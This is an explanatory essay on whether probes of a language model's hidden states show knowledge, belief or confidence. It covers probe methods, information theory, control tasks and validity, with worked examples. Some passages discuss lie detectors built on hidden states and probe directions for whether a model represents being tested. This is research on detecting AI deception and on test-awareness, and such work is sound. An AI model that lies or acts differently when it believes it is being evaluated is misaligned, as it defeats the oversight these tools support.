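# Whether probes of a language model's internal states show knowledge, belief or confidence

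## Probes and the inference from a score to a mental state

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property from a language model's internal activity. The property may be whether a statement is true, whether a question has an answer, or whether the answer the model is about to write will be correct. Such probes often succeed, and researchers often describe this success by saying that the model "knows" a statement is false, "believes" something it does not write, or "is confident" in its answer. Whether a probe's success supports these descriptions depends on what the probe measures and on what counts as knowledge, belief or confidence.

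Researchers were probing neural networks before they described the results in terms of knowledge, belief or confidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, reports that probing first flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether they could extract syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a network's activations. Saying that a network "encodes" sentence length is uncontroversial. A probe for truth uses the same method and produces the same kind of number, and only the change of target makes it tempting to describe the result as belief.

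### From text to hidden states

A language model cuts its input into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, use the prompt "New Orleans is in" to explain what a layer does. First an operation called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the vector for "Orleans" takes something from "New", and the vector for "in" takes something from the whole phrase. Then a small neural network transforms each token's vector separately. Both operations add their result to the existing vector and do not overwrite it:

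new vector = old vector + attention output + small-network output

A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. "Louisiana" should get a high probability here and "banana" a low one. To produce text, the system picks a likely token, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again.

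Any information that affects the next token has to reach the model's final hidden state, so hidden states are a sensible place to look for it. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) examined two models, each with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in every hidden state. A probe reads the whole vector because a single number often varies with several unrelated things and so rarely has a plain meaning.

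### How a linear probe reads a state

A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a hidden state had two numbers instead of thousands, and training the probe gave w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. For the state h = (1, 0.5), the score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.0, and sigmoid(1.0) is about 0.73. If the label is "true statement", the probe gives this statement a 73% probability of being true. For h = (0, 1), the score is −1.5 and the output is about 0.18.

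The weights w form a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score rises as a state moves along it. A simpler method, which doesn't require fitting any weights, is to subtract the average hidden state of the negative examples from the average hidden state of the positive examples. If the positive average were (1, 0.5) and the negative average were (0, 1), the difference would be (1, −0.5), which points the same way as w. With real data the two methods usually give somewhat different directions, because a fitted probe's weights also depend on how widely the states scatter around their averages.

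Whether a linear probe finds anything can depend on how the researcher defines the label. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) cite a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to tell black stones from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while those trained to tell the current player's stones from the opponent's reached 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, property and dataset.

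Training adjusts w and b until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples. A linear probe with more weights than examples can fit almost any labelling, even a random one, so a good fit proves little and researchers report results on held-out data. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice answering, uses 90% of the items for training and 10% for testing. A random split is not always enough. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) keeps all the hidden states from a question on the same side of the split, because states from one chain of reasoning are so similar that a probe could do well by recognising the chain. A property is decodable if some probe can predict it on items that the probe was not trained on.

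The usual measure of a probe's performance is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two positives score 1.0 and 0.2 and two negatives score 0.4 and −1.5. The positive scores higher in three of the four positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is useful when one label is rare. In the chain-of-thought study, only 17% of one model's hidden states were positive, so a probe that always answered no would have been right 83% of the time, with an AUROC of only 0.5. However, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave it unchanged but make the outputs useless as probabilities.

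Reading a state does not alter the model. Two further techniques do. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden states while the model runs, and ablation takes out whatever part of a state lies along the direction. Adding −0.4 × w to the state (1, 0.5) gives (0.2, 0.9) and moves the probe's score from 1.0 to −1.0. That much is arithmetic, and the experiment lies in whether the model then writes something different. To ablate, one computes

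h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

which turns (1, 0.5) into (0.4, 0.8). Every state treated in this way has the score −0.5, so the probe can no longer tell any two of them apart, and the researcher watches what the model can still do.

### From "decodable" to "knows"

Azaria and Mitchell's paper, now mainly of historical interest, shows how the wording of a claim can shift within one paper. They gave two models short statements such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34", trained a classifier (a small neural network, not a linear probe) on all topics but one, and tested it on the topic left out. Average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the model. In the abstract they claim that the internal state "can be used to reveal the truthfulness of statements". In the body they mostly put "know" and "believes" in quotation marks, but they also write, without them, that testing on a new topic forces the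 method to "extract the LLM's internal belief". The title attributes knowledge to the internal state and lying to the model, but the labels recorded only whether each statement was true or false, not whether the model was lying.

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied models that write out long chains of steps before answering. They trained a classifier to predict, from the model's hidden state at each intermediate answer, whether that answer was correct. In the abstract, they write that the models "encode information about answer correctness", a much weaker claim than the title's. Because the classifier's scores closely matched how often the answers were correct, they also treated the scores as a measure of the model's confidence. But this calibration is a property of the classifier, which learned from answers labelled right or wrong and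 could be well calibrated even if the model had no attitude to its answers at all.

Other researchers word their claims more cautiously. The title of *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) claims only what the study measured. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses "believe" in its title, but as a question, and lists as a limitation that truth probes "may track coherence or likelihood rather than 'belief'". The full title of *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) gives a mostly negative answer, that internal states mainly reflect the recall of knowledge, not truthfulness.

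### The inference in five premises

Written out in full, the route from a score to a mental state looks like this:

1. The probe predicts the label on new items.
2. So the hidden states carry information about the label.
3. The score tracks the property that the probe is named after, and not something that merely goes along with it.
4. The model uses that information in its own later computation.
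5. A state that the model uses in this way meets the conditions for knowledge, belief or credence (a degree of belief).

If all five conditions hold, the model knows, believes or has a credence. A high AUROC on held-out items is evidence that the first condition holds.

If a simple probe successfully predicts a property on new test items, we can infer with little further argument that the hidden states contain information about that property. Barez and colleagues warn that a very flexible probe may itself compute the property from unrelated signals. Its success would then show what someone could work out from the hidden states, but little about how the model represents anything.

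A probe for "correctness" may also rely on features that merely correlate with correctness. The study of code correctness reports that prompt length alone partly predicts whether a model's code will pass its tests. A hidden state is likely to contain some information about prompt length too, so this may account for part of the probe's success.

A model's internal state can also hold information that the model never uses again. Barez and colleagues call this "leftover" information from earlier processing, and say it is inappropriate to conclude from probing alone that a model uses a property. Researchers use steering and ablation to test whether it does.

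The last premise is philosophical, and no experiment can settle it without a prior account of what knowledge or belief is. Nearly every account requires knowledge, but not belief, to be true, so the right labels for training a probe depend on which of the two it is meant to detect. Azaria and Mitchell took most of their labels from reference tables. If a model had picked up a falsehood, a belief probe should ideally output "true" for it, but their training procedure would count that output as a mistake. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Testing a probe's predictions on held-out data mainly addresses accuracy.

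Some sceptics would reject the last premise because a language model only predicts sequences and so cannot know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses a system's goal with the means it uses to reach that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in some domains. This reply seems right, but it shows only that the premise could be true and doesn't support any particular probe.

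There is also a gap between readout and mental state when the readout is not a classifier. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) discusses experiments in which a model played a guessing game about a secret concept. The experimenters branched the conversation at various turns, asked the model which secret it had chosen, and treated the reply as its internal belief state. When the replies drifted, they concluded that the belief was changing. Another interpretation is that each reply shows only which concept the model favours when asked, and that there may have been no earlier belief to change.

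### Operational definitions and equivocation

A researcher can avoid the hard premises by adopting an operational definition, which makes a word mean the result of a stated measurement. The idea goes back to the physicist P. W. Bridgman, who wrote in 1927 that "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism*, 2009). *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) openly uses such a definition. Under it, a model knows a label V at some layer "to the degree a linear observer predicts V" from the hidden state there.

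This definition is exact and makes clear what was measured. It treats knowledge as a matter of degree and allows comparisons between layers and between models. Problems arise when "know" is then used in a broader sense. Villuri and colleagues asked a small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half of the conclusions did, but the model answered YES every time. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, so by definition the model knows which conclusions are valid. They then remark, "The model just never tells us," which relies on the broader sense.

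In ordinary speech someone who knows a thing and never tells is holding it back. That thought draws on the everyday sense of "knows", in which a knower can normally answer a question or act on what it knows, and the stipulated sense includes none of this. An argument that changes the meaning of a word halfway commits the fallacy of equivocation. It looks valid because the word stays the same. (Villuri and colleagues' own diagnosis is duller than reticence: the model sets its threshold between YES and NO in the wrong place.)

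If "knows" is stipulated to mean "is linearly decodable", even very simple measurements meet the definition. The number of tokens in a programming prompt predicts with an AUROC of 0.657 whether the model's code will pass its tests, so by the same definition the token count "knows", to a modest degree, whether the code works. A fair test of any conclusion is to replace "knows" with "is linearly decodable" wherever a paper uses it. That validity is linearly decodable from the states of a model that always answers YES remains an interesting finding under this wording, but the claim that the model conceals what it knows is no longer supported.

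### What hangs on the wording

For some purposes, it hardly matters whether a probe's score is said to show knowledge, belief or confidence. In abstention, a system declines to answer, or flags its answer, when a score indicates a likely error. Azaria and Mitchell proposed that a model mark statements that their classifier classified as false, or delete them and write new ones. Zhang and colleagues used their classifier to stop the model's reasoning once the score for an intermediate answer was high enough, which saved up to 24% of the tokens without losing accuracy. Both uses require a classifier to predict correctness well on the material at hand, whether or not its score measures belief. Good prediction on one kind of material may not carry over to another. A classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on school mathematics problems had an AUROC of 0.82 on further problems of the same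 kind, but 0.56 on logic puzzles.

A lie detector has to track more than truth, because a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false. *Truth is Universal* (2024) presents classifiers on hidden states as lie detectors, but a score that tracks truth will flag an honest mistake as readily as a lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) is meant to separate honesty from accuracy, so it elicits a model's beliefs before counting anything as a lie, though it acknowledges that attributing beliefs to language models is still disputed. Cooney, Africa and Irving want lie detectors tested on models that demonstrably hold information contrary to what they say, an argument that *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* takes up.

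Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job candidates and gives reasons for its recommendations. An employer might suspect that gender influenced a recommendation. A probe that accurately predicts the candidate's gender from the model's hidden states would not show whether it did, because those states could encode gender from the first line of the application even if the model made no use of it.

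## What an accurate probe establishes

If a probe can predict a job candidate's gender from a model's hidden states, those states carry information about gender. But the model computed them from the application, which carries the same information. For most labels, premise 2, that the hidden states carry information about the label, was true before anyone trained a probe. Premise 3, that the score tracks the property the probe is named after, is much harder to establish, and accuracy is weak evidence for it.

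### Hidden states and the text they come from

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treated probing as an attempt to estimate mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Write X for the text, h for the hidden states and Y for the label. Then

I(Y; h) = H(Y) − H(Y | h)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before one sees the hidden states, and H(Y | h) is the uncertainty left afterwards, both in bits. If half the statements in a dataset are true, H(Y) is 1 bit. If the hidden states settle every case, H(Y | h) is 0 and the mutual information is the full 1 bit.

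No computation on X can add information about Y that X lacked, a theorem of information theory called the data-processing inequality. The model computes h from X, so I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; X). If no two texts produce the same hidden states, a second computation could in principle recover the text from the hidden states. The same theorem then gives I(Y; X) ≤ I(Y; h), so the two amounts are equal.

Pimentel and colleagues had to assume that different texts give different hidden states. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have since proved this for transformer language models, which are built from the attention layers described earlier. They also ran billions of tests on six models without finding two texts that gave the same hidden states. The proof has conditions, but *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) confirms that they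 all hold for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The equality applies to the states of all tokens taken together. A single token's state may hold less information, since it depends only on the words up to that point.

The inequality also applies to labels about the model itself, such as whether its next answer will be correct. For a fixed model, the hidden states are a function of the text, so they cannot contain more information about the next answer than the text does. Extracting that information from the text might require a copy of the model, but mutual information doesn't depend on how much computation that takes.

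Pimentel and colleagues argued that if probing means estimating mutual information, two conclusions follow, both of which many researchers found hard to accept. The first is that looking for syntax in hidden states is pointless, because the answer is known in advance. The second is that researchers should always use the most accurate probe available, however complex, because a weaker probe only gives a worse estimate. On this view, a probe that finds structure in the states is no different from a probe that learns the task.

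Their own experiments show that this leaves out how easily a probe can extract the information. They trained probes to tag parts of speech in eleven languages, once on the hidden states of BERT (an earlier language model) and once on fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence. BERT's states should hold at least as much information about the tag, because the word can be recovered from them. But the estimate for BERT was higher in only five languages, and in Turkish it was lower by 4.2% of the total uncertainty about the tag. Pimentel and colleagues thought the probes had too little training data to learn to extract all the information in BERT's states. They therefore urged researchers to study ease of extraction, though they did not define it.

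### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) offers a definition. An army's encrypted messages have high mutual information with its plans, yet an opponent without the key can do nothing with them. The remedy is to fix a family V of predictors, for instance all linear probes, and count only the information that some member of V can exploit:

I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h)

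Here H_V(Y | h) is the lowest average of −log₂(probability given to the correct label) that any predictor in V can reach with h as input, and H_V(Y) is the lowest average any can reach with no input.

A small example shows how a model can make more information usable without creating any. Let a be 1 if the claim inside a sentence is true, and let b be 1 if the sentence negates that claim. The true sentences "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Italy" have (a, b) = (1, 0) and (0, 1). The false sentences "Paris is in Italy" and "Paris is not in France" have (0, 0) and (1, 1). If an early hidden state is just the pair (a, b), a linear score with weights w₁ and w₂ gives the true sentences w₁ and w₂, and the false ones 0 and w₁ + w₂. Both pairs of scores have the same midpoint, so the AUROC is 0.5 for any weights. If the four cases are equally common, a linear probe can do no better than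 assign every sentence a 50% probability of being true. The state completely determines the label, so the two share 1 bit of mutual information, but a linear probe can use none of it. If a later layer computes whether exactly one of a and b is 1 and stores the result in a third coordinate, a linear probe can use the full bit.

*Data Checklist* (2024), which uses usable information to test datasets, makes the same point in general terms. A feature computed from a text can hold more usable information than the text itself without violating the data-processing inequality.

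Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, used the idea to answer Pimentel and colleagues. If someone gives every sentence its own whole number, that number has the same mutual information with any property as BERT's hidden states do, but nobody would want to probe it. They argue that estimating mutual information was therefore never the goal of probing. A probe can show that a model's processing of its input has made a property easier to predict.

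This seems the right answer, but "usable" depends on the choice of V. The information a linear probe can use may differ from the information the model's later layers can use. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice as a hypothesis about how the model lays out the information, and they deliberately avoid naming a correct family. Premise 2 can then be read in two ways. If it is about mutual information, no probe is needed to establish it. If it is about information usable by a linear probe, it adds little to premise 1, and good accuracy on new items establishes it.

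The more interesting question is what the hidden states offer beyond something simpler. The obvious test is to train one probe on the hidden states, another on a baseline B such as context-free word vectors, and subtract. This can mislead. Imagine a state that encodes parts of speech only for ambiguous words. It would do worse than the word vectors, since most words are not ambiguous, and the subtraction would hide the one thing the state adds. Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes:

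gain = performance on [B, h] − performance on [B, 0]

Hewitt and colleagues compared two ways of measuring what RoBERTa's hidden states encode beyond its word vectors. The first subtracts the score of a probe trained on the word vectors from the score of a probe trained on the hidden state. The second, conditional probing, compares a probe given both the word vectors and the hidden state with a probe given the word vectors and zeros in place of the hidden state. Subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later of RoBERTa's twelve layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already in the word vectors fades, while the rest persists into deeper layers. For named entities and sentiment, the two methods showed the same pattern across layers.

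### What the usual controls rule out

A probe may be accurate because of its own capacity to learn. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this capacity with control tasks. In the one for part-of-speech tagging, each distinct word gets one of 45 tags at random and keeps it wherever it appears. A probe can get these tags right only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. The paper defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

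A linear probe on the hidden states of ELMo, a language model from 2018, scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Cutting the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6, with 97.2% accuracy on the real tags.

Selectivity also showed a much larger difference between a trained and an untrained network than accuracy did. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on the untrained network, which had random weights, and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. Selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied far more on recognising words.

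A control task tests whether a probe could have succeeded by memorising which label goes with which word. Pimentel and colleagues object that a lookup table is the ideal "probe" for such a task, and that memorising words is a large part of knowing a language, so it is odd to penalise it. The prompt-based method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reached 74% on random tags, only about 20 points below its accuracy on real ones, although other tests in the paper suggested it was the most selective method. The paper questions the assumption that hidden states cannot contain what is needed for random labels. Those labels depend only on word identity, which the hidden states contain. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead to measure how many bits it takes to transmit the labels together with the probe, which penalises memorising without a separate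 control task.

Assigning labels by word does not work well as a control for a truth probe, because each statement usually appears only once. The natural control is to shuffle the labels among the examples. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues, 2021) presents a software tool for probing that assigns random labels to examples unless the user supplies a control task. A probe trained on shuffled labels can't learn anything that applies to new items, so a score above chance on those items suggests a fault in the procedure, such as duplicates shared between the training and test data.

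Shuffling the labels also shows how high a score chance can produce when researchers report the best of many. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested this on directions for evaluation awareness, which are supposed to show whether a model represents its prompt as a test. The usual score for such a direction is the largest distance of its AUROC from 0.5 at any layer. Because there are dozens of layers to choose from, and distances below 0.5 count as well as those above, a meaningless direction can score fairly well. When Noël randomly flipped the labels behind published directions for four models, each in two prompt formats, the resulting directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. A shuffled-label control can rule out this kind of luck, but *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) stresses that it doesn't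 show whether the model uses the information the direction carries.

A text baseline tests whether the label was easy to predict from the words alone. Noël trained a classifier on word counts from the same 400 prompts, a mix of test questions and real user requests. It separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.515 when the labels were shuffled. Words such as "choice" and "would" indicated a test question, while "write" and "message" indicated a request. Any direction that responds to the multiple-choice format would therefore do well on these prompts, even if it had nothing to do with evaluation. Noël adds that this result doesn't show whether words predict the label better than hidden states do, because only the word classifier was trained on these prompts' labels.

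If a probe is no more accurate than a text baseline trained on the same labels, its accuracy gives no reason to think that the model has computed anything beyond surface features of the text. If the probe is clearly more accurate, the model's internal states contain usable information that the baseline could not extract from the text, though this need not be the property the probe is named after. The same comparison matters for probes of answerability and confidence, because the wording of a question can make the label much easier to predict.

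### Two perfect scores with different contents

Psychologists faced a similar problem with questionnaires. A high score on an anxiety test may reflect anxiety or depression, which often occur together. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the property it is named after. Evidence is convergent if it shows that the score agrees with other measures of that property or changes when the property changes. It is discriminant if it shows that the score does not depend on a different property when the intended one is held fixed. A probe's success in predicting held-out labels is convergent evidence, but it may provide no discriminant evidence. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives a short proof of this.

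Let T be the property a probe is meant to measure, say whether a restaurant review praises the service, and let N be a nuisance, whether it praises the food. Both are either 0 or 1. One probe gives the score T, another gives T + αN, where α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.6 there are four cases:

| Service praised (T) | Food praised (N) | Score T | Score T + 0.6N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
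| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |

Both scores rank every review that praises the service above every review that does not. For T + 0.6N, the lowest score with praise for the service is 1 and the highest without it is 0.6. Both probes therefore have an AUROC of exactly 1 on this test set and on any larger one. But rewriting only the sentence about the food leaves T unchanged and changes T + 0.6N by 0.6. Distinguishing the two probes requires an edit of this kind or a comparison of reviews with the same service rating and different food ratings.

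The proof requires α below 1, but a probe with α above 1, which gives more weight to the food than to the service, can also predict service very accurately. With α = 1.2, a review that praises only the food scores 1.2 and outranks one that praises only the service, which scores 1. If the four cases are equally common, the AUROC drops to 0.75 and the problem is visible. But if service and food agree in 90% of reviews, only 10% of the reviews that praise the service are negative about the food, and only 10% of the others praise the food. The misranked pairs then make up 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of all pairs, so the AUROC is 0.99.

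### How much this matters in practice

Klein looked for such mixtures in two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using four pairs of target and nuisance:

- the service and the food in restaurant reviews;
- occupation (surgeon or nurse) and gender in short biographies;
- negative sentiment and the use of negation in Amazon reviews;
- negative sentiment and the use of the first person in Amazon reviews.

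For each pair, Klein fitted 70 ordinary linear probes, which differed in layer, method and settings, on three samples of training data. In the most strongly correlated training data, target and nuisance agreed in 90% of the examples. Klein then edited test texts to change only the nuisance. People had already written such edits for the restaurant reviews. For the other texts, a language model proposed them, for instance replacing "doesn't work" with "fails" to remove a negation. An edit counted only if two language models accepted it. Nuisance sensitivity is the average change in the score after an edit, divided by the average gap in score between the two target classes. For the score T + 0.6N, it would be 0.6.

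On the restaurant reviews with Qwen, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.966, and nine probes were statistically equivalent to it within a margin of 0.01. Editing only the food sentiment shifted these probes' "service" scores by 0.54 to 0.83 of the gap between the classes. For Gemma, the range was 0.25 to 0.63. On the biographies, where 65 of Qwen's probes were equivalent to the best, changing the person's gender moved the occupation score by 0.09 to 0.42 of the surgeon-nurse gap. Negation had little effect, at most 0.12. For comparison, Klein replaced neutral words with synonyms, which typically moved scores by 0.01 to 0.06.

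Klein found that, among good probes, higher accuracy did not reliably go with lower nuisance sensitivity. The rank correlation between the two ran from −0.61 to +0.38 and changed sign between settings. Evidence that a probe responds to what it is meant to measure did not identify the purer probes either. When Klein used edits that changed the service rating, the scores of all the best restaurant probes moved by 0.84 to 1.19 of the class gap, as they should, but their sensitivity to the food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

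Much of the trouble comes from the training data. A probe can pick up a nuisance feature that has no natural tie to its target, simply because the two happen to occur together in the dataset. In Amazon reviews, the first person is about equally common in positive and negative reviews (68% and 66%), while negation is twice as common in negative ones. But when Klein resampled the data so that each of these features coincided with negative sentiment 90% of the time, the probes picked up the first person more strongly than negation.

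Training on decorrelated data, in which the target does not predict the nuisance, removed most of the effect. For the biographies and both Amazon settings, the average shift fell to within 0.08 of zero. On restaurant reviews, it fell to between 0.02 and 0.28 for Qwen, but individual scores still moved by about 0.25, some up and some down, and these moves mostly cancelled out in the average. Klein attributes part of the remaining effect to the directions for service and food lying close together in the hidden states, with a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

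Where decorrelated data are not available, a researcher can still choose the probe with the highest AUROC on items where target and nuisance disagree, which requires labels for the nuisance but no edited texts. When Klein did this for the restaurant reviews with Qwen, the average shift fell from 0.69 to 0.54 and ordinary AUROC fell by 0.012. The shift fell to 0.34 when the candidates included probes from which Klein had first removed the nuisance's directions. A high AUROC on the disagreeing items does not prove that a probe is valid, because a probe that measured only the absence of praise for the food would also rank the service perfectly on those items.

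The exact sizes of the shifts are somewhat uncertain. The judges accepted only 86 of the 210 food edits, and counting all 210 makes the shifts on restaurant reviews larger. Two more language models checked 50 of the accepted negation edits and rated 12% and 22% of them as faulty. Each setting tests one nuisance at a time, so a probe that passes may still respond to a nuisance nobody has identified. Klein studied linear probes on two mid-sized models and asked what a score tracks in the text, not what the model computes with it. These limits don't affect the proof, which requires no data.

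A truth probe may respond to something other than truth, such as whether a statement sounds plausible, how common its wording is or whether it contains a negation. A probe trained on well-known facts and obvious falsehoods could have the same AUROC, near 1, whether it scores truth alone or plausibility just as much.

### Dependence on the wording of the prompt

Researchers build many directions from prompts they write to bring out a property, and these directions can also pick up the prompts' wording. A direction for evaluation awareness, for example, is the average hidden state for prompts that announce a test minus the average for prompts that describe ordinary use. Both kinds of prompt can be worded in many ways. Noël wrote six of each, combined them into 36 pairs, and put the same task text in all of them.

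The wording of the prompts determined whether larger models appeared more or less aware of being tested. One of Noël's prompts is an announcement of a trial monitored by an oversight team. When Noël contrasted it with a prompt about an agent halfway through a live job, the scores of four Qwen2.5 models rose with size, from 0.170 for the smallest to 0.217 for the largest (a correlation of +0.94). When Noël contrasted it with a prompt about a private everyday chat, the scores fell with size, from 0.242 to 0.188 (a correlation of −0.82). Across all 36 pairs of prompts, the correlation was positive 21 times and negative 15 times. Two earlier studies had reported opposite signs for this relationship, and both results fall within the range that Noël obtained with a single method.

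Four models are few for a correlation, so Noël repeated the analysis on separate halves of the test items. The slopes for the different wordings largely reproduced, with an estimated reliability of 0.87. In two other model families, the slopes were also positive for some wordings and negative for others. The directions depend on the wording too. Two directions built from the same pair of prompts on different task texts had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

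Noël also divided the variation in the scores by source. Differences between the four models accounted for 0.8%. Far more came from how each model responded to each wording, so using more wordings improves a comparison between models, but testing on more items hardly helps. Noël estimates that a fair ranking needs about nine wordings, if the true differences between models are as large as the published ones suggest. These percentages come from one model family, and Noël warns that their sizes do not carry over to others. One of the two earlier scaling results still held after the only correction Noël could apply to it.

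These results concern the measuring procedure, and models may well represent whether someone is testing them. A prompt about a private chat differs from an announcement of a test in topic, tone and what it implies about evaluation, and the subtraction keeps all these differences. In terms of Klein's example, each choice of wording probably introduces its own N. Researchers build directions for truthfulness and refusal in the same way.

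### What a failed linear probe does not show

A linear probe that scores at chance does not show that the information is missing, since the hidden states together determine the whole text. In the Paris example, the state determined the correct label in every case, but no linear probe could beat an AUROC of 0.5. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general case, in which a highly non-linear encoding can have high mutual information with a property but little usable information about it.

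Lee and colleagues collect several examples of such encodings in real models. Some models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in a circle, and the numbers in two-digit sums lie on a spiral. No single direction can put points on a circle in order, because the score rises along one half of the circle and falls along the other. A researcher who looked for a "day of the week" direction would therefore find a poor fit, even though the model represents each day distinctly. A linear probe can also fail because the researcher labels the board differently from the way the model organises it, as the Othello probes showed.

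A probe may also fail because it had too few training examples or was trained on the wrong layer or token. In the Turkish result for BERT, for example, the probe recovered less from the hidden states than from word vectors, even though the word vectors cannot contain more information than the hidden states. So a negative result shows only that this kind of probe did not find the property in these states with this much data.

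A more flexible probe may find information that a simpler one misses, but it can also learn random labels. On a task that asks which word in a sentence another word depends on, Hewitt and Liang's simplest probe reached 89.0% and a small neural network reached 92.3%. They take this as a sign that the simpler probe misses some information about syntax. But the same network scored 93.0% on the control task, where the labels were random.

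## When the model itself uses what a probe reads

A forester can reliably tell a felled tree's age by counting its rings, but the tree itself does not use this information to grow. Similarly, a truth probe may read information in a language model's internal states that the model does not use. Premise 4, that the model uses the information in its later computation, is meant to exclude this possibility.

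Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, use the small Othello model to explain how a probe could work out something the model had not computed. The model was given only lists of moves, yet probes on its hidden states identified each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7%. Even if the hidden states recorded only the moves, a flexible enough probe could learn the rules of Othello from its own training, read off the moves and work out the board. It might be just as accurate as a probe on a model that did compute the board.

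### What makes a state a representation

In philosophy, an internal state is a representation if it stands in for something else in a system's processing. Representation is a weaker notion than belief. *Operationalizing Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives three criteria for representation, all relative to a task. For example, the task might be to fill the gap in "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the property represented is the grammatical number of the subject.

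- **Information.** The hidden states carry information about the property. A probe can tell from the state at the gap whether the subject is singular or plural.
- **Use.** The model uses this information to perform the task. If a researcher changes the state from "singular" to "plural", the model switches from "locks" to "lock".
- **Misrepresentation.** It is possible, at least in principle, for the state to be wrong about the property. The nearby word "keys" might produce a "plural" state, so that the model writes "lock".

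The misrepresentation criterion distinguishes an error about one thing from a correct record of another. If the state were "plural" exactly when the nearest noun is plural, it would be more natural to say that it represents the nearest noun and is always right.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are together sufficient for representation. A state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in circumstances don't disrupt it. A street map of Toronto carries information about the streets and about the ink the printer had. Its owner uses the information about the streets to find the way but does nothing that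 depends on the information about the ink, so the map represents only the streets. Tree rings fail these conditions because nothing the tree does depends on the information they carry about its age.

Yetman leaves out misrepresentation. According to Yetman, Harding includes it because correct representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. But a driver who always holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, and a driver whose map is right only about the highways will do well by staying on them. Accuracy alone therefore explains neither success nor failure. Yetman adds that knowledge is presumably a representational state, yet it cannot be false.

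These cases count against Harding's reason for the criterion more than against the criterion itself. The highway map meets the criterion, since calling its side streets wrong assumes that a map can misrepresent. Knowledge is not a clear counterexample either, because a state of the same kind could have been false, and would then have been mere belief. A probe meant to detect beliefs must allow for false ones, so the criterion seems worth keeping for this purpose.

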